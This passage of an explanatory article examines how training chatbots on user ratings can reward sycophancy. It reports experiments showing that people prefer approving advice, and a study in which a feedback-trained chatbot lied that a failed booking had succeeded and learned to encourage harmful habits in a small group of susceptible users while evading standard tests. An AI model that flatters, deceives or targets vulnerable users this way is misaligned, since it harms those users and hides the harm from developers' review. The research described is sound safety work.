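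This January 2026 study is also one of the few detailed disclosures about thumbs data from a major developer. It describes human feedback as still central to training chatbots in general and warns of problematic incentives if companies train preference models on thumbs ratings. The conditional wording leaves open whether Anthropic does so.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Because the Claude data come from ordinary use, they can't show whether validation caused the high ratings. Cheng and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 2,405 Americans to advice that approved or disapproved of their behaviour in a conflict.

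In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the person to be in the wrong, and this verdict served as the independent standard. Participants read a reply that either approved of their behavior, contradicting the verdict, or agreed with the verdict. In the third experiment, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how participants who received approval differed from those who received disapproval.

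| Experiment | Rated quality of the advice | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | +9% | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | +15% | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +9% | +25% | −10% |

People gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to apologise or change. They also trusted the approving chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Rated quality differed by only about half a point to one point on a seven-point scale, but training on millions of ratings can turn a small average preference into consistent behaviour in the model.

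The first two experiments are better evidence than the live chats that ratings can diverge from quality. Nobody judged who had been at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chats. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Cheng and colleagues explain that they instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, regardless of what had happened. A participant who had behaved well was right to give the disapproving chatbot a low rating. The live-chat experiment shows that people prefer approval, but it doesn't show how often that preference is mistaken.

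None of the experiments included neutral advice, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore reflect dislike of harsh criticism rather than a preference for flattery. The Reddit verdict is a majority opinion about manners and morals, and other communities might judge the same conflicts differently.

The second experiment showed another bias in ratings. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. All the replies came from an AI, but participants rated their quality 0.64 points higher when told that a person had written them. This difference was about as large as the effect of approval in the first experiment. But participants who were told that the advice came from an AI were just as likely to become convinced that they were right.

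Ordinary chatbots also often side with the user. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which Reddit users had judged the writer at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. This doesn't prove that user ratings had made them sycophantic, since the models came from several companies with different training methods.

### Training on simulated users

A direct test of whether training on user ratings makes a chatbot more harmful would compare a chatbot trained on them with one that wasn't. Running that test on real people in a crisis would be unethical, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used language models to play the users and rate the answers. The chatbot was a small Llama model that had already been safety-trained. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, made most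 of the judgments about whether its answers were harmful.

In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. The researchers knew that any claim of success was false, but the user couldn't check, so lying tended to get better ratings than admitting the error.

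In another setting, users asked for support with problems such as addiction. Williams and colleagues had most of these users reward sound advice and a minority reward encouragement of their harmful habits. Even when the minority was only 2%, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage their habits, while still giving the others appropriate advice. A random sample of 100 conversations would include about two with these users, so a developer reviewing it could easily mistake the harmful replies for isolated errors.

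Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change after training, and they showed no change when only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. Filtering the training conversations reduced the harm in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The experiment can't show how common such users are, because the researchers instructed the simulated ones to reward harmful answers. In the support setting, their profiles also described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the chatbot still learned to target them when the researchers removed these descriptions. The results show that training can teach a chatbot to target a small group of users who reward bad advice, and the Claude data suggest that some real users reward it.

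Paid annotators can also reward flattery or miss a lie. But a chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. Users reveal their hopes, fears and opinions in the conversation, so training on their ratings can make a chatbot behave differently with each kind of user.
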